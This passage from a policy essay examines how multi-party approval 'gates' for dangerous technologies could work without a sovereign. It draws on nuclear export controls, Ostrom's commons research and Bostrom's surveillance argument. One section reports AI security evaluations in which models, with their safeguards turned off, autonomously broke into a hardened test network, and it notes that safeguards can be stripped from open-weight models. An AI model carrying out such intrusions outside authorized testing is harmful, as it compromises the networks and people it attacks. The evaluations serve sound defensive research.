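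Programming errors in cryptographic software are probably a more immediate danger than flaws in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic reports that the model had already found exploitable errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which other programs use for encryption and signatures.

#### Where the seeds came from

AI has also cleared up an old suspicion about signatures. Many of them depend on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve, and in 2000 the US government adopted a standard set of curves. Computers had derived the curves from starting numbers called seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. If the agency had known of a secret weakness that affected a small fraction of curves, it could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve. People had some reason to worry, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard,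 for generating random numbers, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time. Valsorda wrote his own program to confirm this, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The technique that had worried people most would have required choosing from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and rejected some of the results, it would have had only about 2³⁰ seeds to choose from, roughly a trillion times fewer. He can't explain why about half of the usable seeds never appeared in the standard, but his calculation allows for that.

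A deliberate backdoor in these curves is now much less plausible, and most cryptographers had already trusted them. But doubts lasted for more than 20 years because one agency had not explained where a few numbers came from. Rival governments designing a gate together could avoid such doubts by generating these numbers jointly and in public.

### Breaking in for $168

Stealing keys or altering a screen usually starts with breaking into a computer network, and AI has made such break-ins cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, broke into its hardest network so far, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The table uses figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in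 five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure.

Real break-ins would be harder. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models this way. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the tests on real software and hardware described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved only 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "elite".

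Safeguards may not hold attackers back for long, because people can remove them from models they have downloaded. The Decoder reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on an earlier AISI network. If that gap holds, anyone could have a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. Open models can also be cheap. A test run that cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models cost $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

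Breaking into five keyholders' networks at $168 each would cost $840, compared with $500,000 to bribe the five cheapest keyholders in the earlier example. The threshold still helps if the keyholders' networks are separate and guarded. If defenders had an even chance of catching each break-in, an attacker would get into all five unnoticed about 3% of the time. If one company ran all five keyholders' systems, a single break-in could be enough, as it was at Ronin.

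### Showing keyholders what they are signing

Keyholders can make their keys harder to steal by keeping each one in a small signing device that never connects to the internet. But someone who breaks into a keyholder's ordinary computer can still put a false order on the screen, as happened at Bybit. In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits recommended that keyholders check each order with a second program on a separate, secure computer. The program calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order, and the keyholder compares it with the hash on the signing device.

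The second computer and its software should come from a different source, and so should each keyholder's device. Thieves recently stole an estimated $86 million or more from over 300 wallets made by Ledger. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that the devices seem to have come from a single reseller, and that researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and antenna that sent the owner's secrets to the thieves. Nine keyholders who bought their devices from that reseller could all have lost their keys in the same way. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share faults too, but an attacker would still have to find a shared fault.

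Matching hashes prove that both machines have the same order, but keyholders also need to know what the order would do. For a DNA request, each keyholder's own software could name, in plain words, the organism that the sequence most resembles. For a large AI job, it could show how many chips the job would use and for how long. Describing an order's effects is much easier if the gate accepts only a few simple kinds of order. Trail of Bits notes that Bybit's wallet allowed a type of order that could change the wallet's own software. A gate should handle any change to itself separately, with a higher approval threshold and a longer wait.

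A delay before the gate acts would give people time to discover a deception, but only if somebody is looking for one. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so its operators might not have noticed the theft during a three-day delay either. The gate should announce every pending order to people who did not approve it, through a channel that the keyholders' systems don't control. Small, routine orders could still go through at once. After the theft, Sky Mavis decided to require a person's involvement in withdrawals as large as the stolen ones, and a gate run by AI delegates could apply the same rule to its most dangerous requests.

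## Who stops people from going around the gate if there is no sovereign?

Someone who owns a DNA synthesizer without a lock has no need to bribe keyholders or forge their signatures. Evasion leads to the most serious objection to running a multi-party rule without a sovereign:

1. A gate prevents a catastrophe only if nobody can get around it.
2. Stopping people everywhere from getting around it takes power over everyone.
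3. Whoever has power over everyone is a sovereign.

None of the three claims holds in every case. Where all three hold, the rule either fails or creates the sovereign its designers hoped to do without. Whether they hold depends largely on how many people could carry out the dangerous action alone and what they would have to buy first.

### How much evasion is too much?

A gate can still work if only a few people try to get around it and most of them fail. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

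| Attempts to evade the gate each year | Chance that at least one succeeds, if 1% of attempts do | Success rate that would keep the yearly risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 500 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 800,000 |

Governments might secretly try to build nuclear weapons five times a year. If one person in every million tried to make a catastrophic weapon at home each year, there would be 8,000 attempts, and ordinary police work could hardly keep the success rate down to one in 800,000.

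In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which people need only glass, metal and a battery to make a nuclear bomb. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city, and that no punishment would deter them. He argues that such a weapon would almost certainly devastate civilization unless governments changed drastically. Nobody could confiscate all the world's glass and metal, so states would have to watch people closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing an attack.

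In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income. A single state that refused to monitor its citizens could be enough for a catastrophe, so he adds that some global institution would need the power to compel states too.

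Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology will ever exist. He deliberately says little about the dangers of his solution, but mentions that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. Buterin makes a related objection in *d/acc*, arguing that the center is often the source of the risk.

Bostrom's argument is hard to refute for a weapon made from household materials, but he accepts that narrower measures can help when a weapon requires something scarce. To reduce biological risk, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesize DNA for everyone who needs it. Controlling those companies would take much less power than controlling everyone who might want to misuse their products.

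### Would rival enforcers merge into one?

Several organizations could perhaps share the job of enforcement, so that none of them ruled. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gives a reason to doubt that this would last. He imagines a society with no government, in which people buy protection from competing agencies. Sooner or later, two agencies take opposite sides in a dispute between their clients. Nozick considers three possible results:

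- One agency keeps winning the fights, and the loser's clients switch to it.
- Each agency wins near its own base, and people move or switch until each agency has its own territory.
- The agencies are evenly matched and tire of fighting, so they agree to let a common court settle their disputes.

In every case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement. Most markets can support several competitors, but the value of a protection agency depends on how strong its rivals are. Few people want the second-strongest agency, so weaker agencies lose clients faster and faster.

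The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that protection agencies sharing a court might still compete on price and on the kind of protection they offer, which may be too much competition for their network to count as a state. The economist Murray Rothbard thought such a network could be stable. According to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, he and Nozick agreed that honest agencies could use force against agencies that protected criminals.

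Today's world looks most like Nozick's separate territories. States have not merged into one, but their borders give evaders somewhere to go.

Even a single enforcer might not be a sovereign if it controlled only one action. For Nozick, a state must at least announce that it will punish everyone it catches using force without its permission. A group that can only refuse requests for pandemic viruses makes no such claim, and it can't tax or draft people.

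This is a good reply as long as the means of enforcement are as narrow as the rule. A lock on a DNA synthesizer can do little besides stop the machine from running, but a police force that can search every building for hidden laboratories can also search for banned books, regardless of the terms of its founding agreement.

### Farmers who police one another

People who share a resource can sometimes enforce rules on each other without an outside authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share fisheries, forests and water supplies, which many theorists expected them to ruin unless such an authority stepped in. Her *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010) reports that her colleagues compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems generally produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and were better maintained than government-run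 ones. The farmers appointed their own monitors and punished people who broke the rules.

Ostrom and her colleagues found something similar in the laboratory. People in groups of eight could earn money by drawing on a shared resource, which paid less if they overused it. When they couldn't talk, they overused it even more than theory predicted. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum possible after paying the fines.

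Systems that last tend to have clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, cheap ways to settle disputes, and penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders. Two-thirds of more than 100 studies supported Ostrom's list of these features. The Nobel Prize organization's *Popular information* adds that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders.

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues for applying these lessons to states because the logic of sharing a resource is similar in a village and between countries. The group sizes are also fairly comparable, since Ostrom studied groups of tens to a few thousand people, and there are about 200 states and several hundred known DNA suppliers.

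But a compliance rate of 90%, which is excellent for a fishery, would be terrible for pandemic viruses. Fish stocks can recover from one poacher, so a village can punish a first offense mildly. If the first offense starts a pandemic, harsher penalties for repeat offenses may come too late. Ostrom's list also includes a government that recognizes the users' right to make their own rules, so even Nepal's farmers operated under a sovereign.

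*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) concludes that most of Ostrom's principles still apply to global resources and risky technologies, with changes. There is only one planet, so people can't learn by comparing many examples, and those who profit from a danger are often not the ones it would hurt. Stern also thinks monitors need to be independent, because the biggest users know the most about their own use and have a reason to underreport it.

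### Forty-eight governments and no headquarters

For about 50 years, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to control a catastrophic technology without a world government. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that countries could misuse technology sold to them for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states responded by forming the group. It now has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China.

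The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, secretariat or general budget. Japan handles its documents, the United States runs its information system and Germany hosts its website. Participants decide by consensus which exports to control and what conditions to attach. For example, a country without nuclear weapons that wants to buy a reactor must accept international inspections of all its nuclear material and ask the seller before passing the technology on. These rules aren't legally binding until each government puts them into its own law.

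All 48 governments in the group must agree to change its guidelines (a 48-of-48 rule), but any one of them can license an export alone (a 1-of-48 rule), and the group never votes on individual sales. This creates a unilateralist's curse. If each government independently had a 2% chance of wrongly approving a particular sale, a buyer who tried all 48 would have a 62% chance of getting at least one approval.

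The group deals with this by having each government tell the others when it refuses to export a *dual-use* item, meaning one with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The others agree not to approve the same sale without consulting that government first. A worldwide gate for DNA could share refused orders in the same way, although its members would have to protect customers' secrets.

#### An exception for India

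In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not let inspectors into all its nuclear facilities, so the group's guidelines ruled out most nuclear trade with it. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* reports that the United States pressed for the exemption while some other governments were reluctant.

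The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption, reproduced in Nonproarchive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), allows sales to India for peaceful use in civil facilities open to inspectors. In return, India had committed to steps such as setting up national export controls and aligning them with the group's. Participants also agreed to inform one another of the sales they approved.

Any one of the 45 governments then in the group could have blocked the waiver, and none did. The waiver brought a major nuclear state closer to the common rules, but it also weakened the principle that countries must accept full inspections before they can trade. A veto is less useful to a government that needs the goodwill of whoever is asking it to agree, so a unanimity rule among very unequal keyholders may protect less than it seems to.

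### The order for a million parts

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist, evaded the suppliers' controls for years. He smuggled designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of the Netherlands and built a network to buy parts for Pakistan's nuclear program. He then used the network to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) estimates that Libya's order for a 10,000-centrifuge plant required about a million parts.

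Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, explains that the Khan network exploited the limits of the suppliers' agreement. Many of Libya's parts came from a factory in Malaysia, which had not joined the agreement. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) add that the network also recruited suppliers inside participating states. Iran and Libya both nearly acquired large enrichment plants before other countries found out, even though both had accepted inspections of their declared nuclear material.

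On October 4, 2003, a German-flagged ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya made an unscheduled stop in southern Italy. American and Italian authorities had given the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. Western intelligence agencies already had informants inside Khan's network, and the seizure gave them proof they could show without exposing those informants. Libya renounced its weapons program two months later.

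Governments then tried to close some of the gaps. The Dispatch (2021) describes a UN Security Council resolution in 2004 that required states to have national controls on nuclear trafficking. It also describes the Proliferation Security Initiative, a coalition of countries that tries to stop dangerous shipments. (Blackford notes that American officials have disagreed about whether the seizure in Italy was part of this initiative.)

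The controls still seem to have made nuclear weapons harder to get. Blackford wrote in 2005 that the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium since the 1970s. If they had been willing to sell one, Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan. His customers got a worse deal than an open market would have offered. Some of his goods were so poor that he had to replace them, and much of the equipment Libya bought was barely unpacked, partly because Libya lacked the expertise to use it.

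It helped that few countries could make the most important equipment, so a small group could cover most of the supply. A weapons program also needed large plants and huge numbers of precisely made parts, which gave inspectors and spies many chances to notice it. And each member of the group was a state and could fine or imprison exporters who broke its rules.

DNA synthesis is harder to control this way, because there are hundreds of suppliers and a dangerous laboratory might fit in one room. AI chips are more like centrifuges, because a large deployment needs thousands of them in one or a few places. The nuclear suppliers' experience is decent evidence that a rule can slow the spread of a technology without a world government. But because national governments licensed the exports, ran the spies and stopped the ship, it isn't evidence that a rule can do so without any governments.

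### What could replace the police?

Controlling a few manufacturers is the most promising substitute for a sovereign. A lock fitted at the factory affects everyone who later owns the machine, so nobody has to police the owners as long as the lock holds. But each manufacturer becomes a root of trust, like the foundation behind SecureDNA, and somebody has to keep the manufacturers honest. Today a government can do this because a factory is large and hard to move. Without governments, rival manufacturers might inspect one another, but they might also agree to ignore each other's violations.

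Large buyers can also pressure sellers, and Mehta and Hopkins think American rules may spread DNA screening abroad this way. A sovereign sets those rules, but hospitals and universities could set similar ones for their own suppliers. Stern adds that publicity can influence even large multinational companies, because they care about their reputations. Neither method has much effect on a small seller with other customers and no reputation to lose.

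People could also refuse to trade with anyone who evaded the gate. Nozick considers this defense against an agency that robs people, and thinks it would work only on very optimistic assumptions about what the agency could keep secret and what each person would lose by joining a boycott. Suppose a DNA company skips screening and saves each of its 1,000 customers $500 a year. A customer who leaves loses $500 and barely reduces the danger, so most will stay.

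AI delegates could make a boycott easier by checking each supplier's certificate before every purchase and warning other delegates about suppliers that had none. This would cost their principals almost nothing beyond the higher price of certified suppliers' goods. If billions of delegates also refused to sell food, electricity or computing to anyone connected with the company, it would soon have to close. But a network that can cut people off from food has much of a sovereign's power to punish, and it could use that power against people because of a false accusation or an unpopular opinion.

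Mutual inspection is the closest to what Ostrom's farmers do. Each party lets the others inspect it, so nobody has to trust a single inspector. Without inspection, promises may mean little. For example, governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group can declare that they follow its guidelines, but the group's participants do not actively check whether they do. Inspection suits enrichment plants and data centers, which are hard to hide. To find a small biological laboratory, inspectors would need access to ordinary buildings, which moves closer to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

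Inspectors also can't stop what they find. If a group ignores them, refuses to sign anything and already has everything it needs, only force can stop it. Several parties could agree to use force jointly, as Rothbard's agencies would, but each might prefer to let the others take the risk.

### When the chokepoint disappears

Technology usually gets cheaper. If the cost of a dangerous project halves every two years, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in 20 years, which many individuals could afford. By then there may be thousands of potential evaders instead of five.

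Rules based on cost can go out of date much sooner. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes a Californian bill that would have covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A leading Chinese model, DeepSeek v3, then appeared with a training cost of only $6 million. He counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but thinks holding technology back can't work forever.

Nuclear controls may already be weakening. RUSI's account notes that more information about centrifuges is now public and that more companies can make the high-quality parts. It also questions whether a determined state still needs a supplier like Khan.

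One response is to move the gate to something still scarce. The suppliers' group did this in 1992, when it began controlling dual-use items after Iraq bought uncontrolled equipment and used it to make controlled equipment. If DNA synthesizers become easy to build, a gate could cover the chemicals they use or the AI tools that design sequences. Expertise was a second barrier for Libya, but a capable AI delegate might supply much of that expertise.

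Before adding a dual-use item to its list, the suppliers' group asks whether weapon builders have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. Anyone running a gate should keep asking the same questions about the chokepoint it depends on. They could also pay trusted specialists to find out, under close supervision, whether someone could now do without the controlled supply, in which case adding more keyholders won't help.

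At that point Bostrom's argument applies much more strongly. People would have to choose between intrusive surveillance and defenses such as vaccines and clean indoor air. The main value of a gate that works for 15 years may be the time it gives them to build those defenses.

### Who replaces the keyholders and changes the rule?

A rule must be amended as the technology it governs changes, and keyholders must be replaced when they die, retire or lose their keys. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains that a new government can join only if it accepts all the guidelines and existing participants admit it by consensus. This keeps out governments that want to weaken the rule from inside.

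But each new member also gains a veto over future changes. If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, the original seven would all accept it 93% of the time, and today's 48 only 62% of the time. The group has also been slow to act at times. It didn't meet regularly between 1978 and 1991, and it began controlling dual-use items only after Iraq had exploited the lack of controls.

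A lower threshold makes changes easier but exposes the rule to capture. Suppose any five of nine keyholders can approve requests and also choose replacements. A faction with five seats can fill every vacancy with its supporters, and will hold all nine seats once the other four keyholders leave. If replacements were instead drawn at random from a pool in which 10% supported the faction, its chance of holding five or more seats after all nine had changed would be less than 0.1%. This protection depends on an honest draw and a well-chosen pool.

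A higher threshold for amendments, as for changes to the gate itself, would also help. With a threshold of five for requests and seven for amendments, a corrupt group of five could open the gate but couldn't rewrite the rule. But any three keyholders could then block a reform.

Making the rule easier to tighten than to loosen would help keyholders respond quickly to new dangers, but it would also let ambitious keyholders expand their power. Suppose five keyholders could add a newly discovered virus to the list, but removing one took seven. Five keyholders could then add more organisms each year until every biologist needed permission to work. A better compromise might be to let five keyholders add something for six months, after which the addition would lapse unless seven agreed to keep it.

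The owners of the gates can act as another check by rejecting an amendment they consider an abuse, as computer operators could reject ICANN's new root key. But owners could also reject a necessary amendment because they want to evade it.

### When keyholders become rulers

The more people depend on what the keyholders can withhold, the closer their joint veto comes to a sovereign's general rule. Few people need smallpox DNA, so keyholders who control it can't demand much by withholding it. But if hospitals, banks and farms all run on chips that need signatures every week, whoever can withhold those signatures can threaten to stop the economy unless people pay a tax or obey some unrelated order.

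Keyholders could also approve their own requests. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five keyholders working together could give themselves an army of AI agents, or a virus along with the only vaccine, while refusing everyone else. They could then threaten people who had never accepted the rule, and they wouldn't need a police force because they could use the capability itself for enforcement.

A rule can reduce this danger by drawing new keyholders for each request, barring keyholders and their close associates from making requests, publishing every approval and keeping control of the gate separate from the keys. But these safeguards protect people only while the keyholders can't remove them. If any k keyholders can approve their own requests, choose their successors and rewrite the rule, they are the sovereign, even if they have never used that power.
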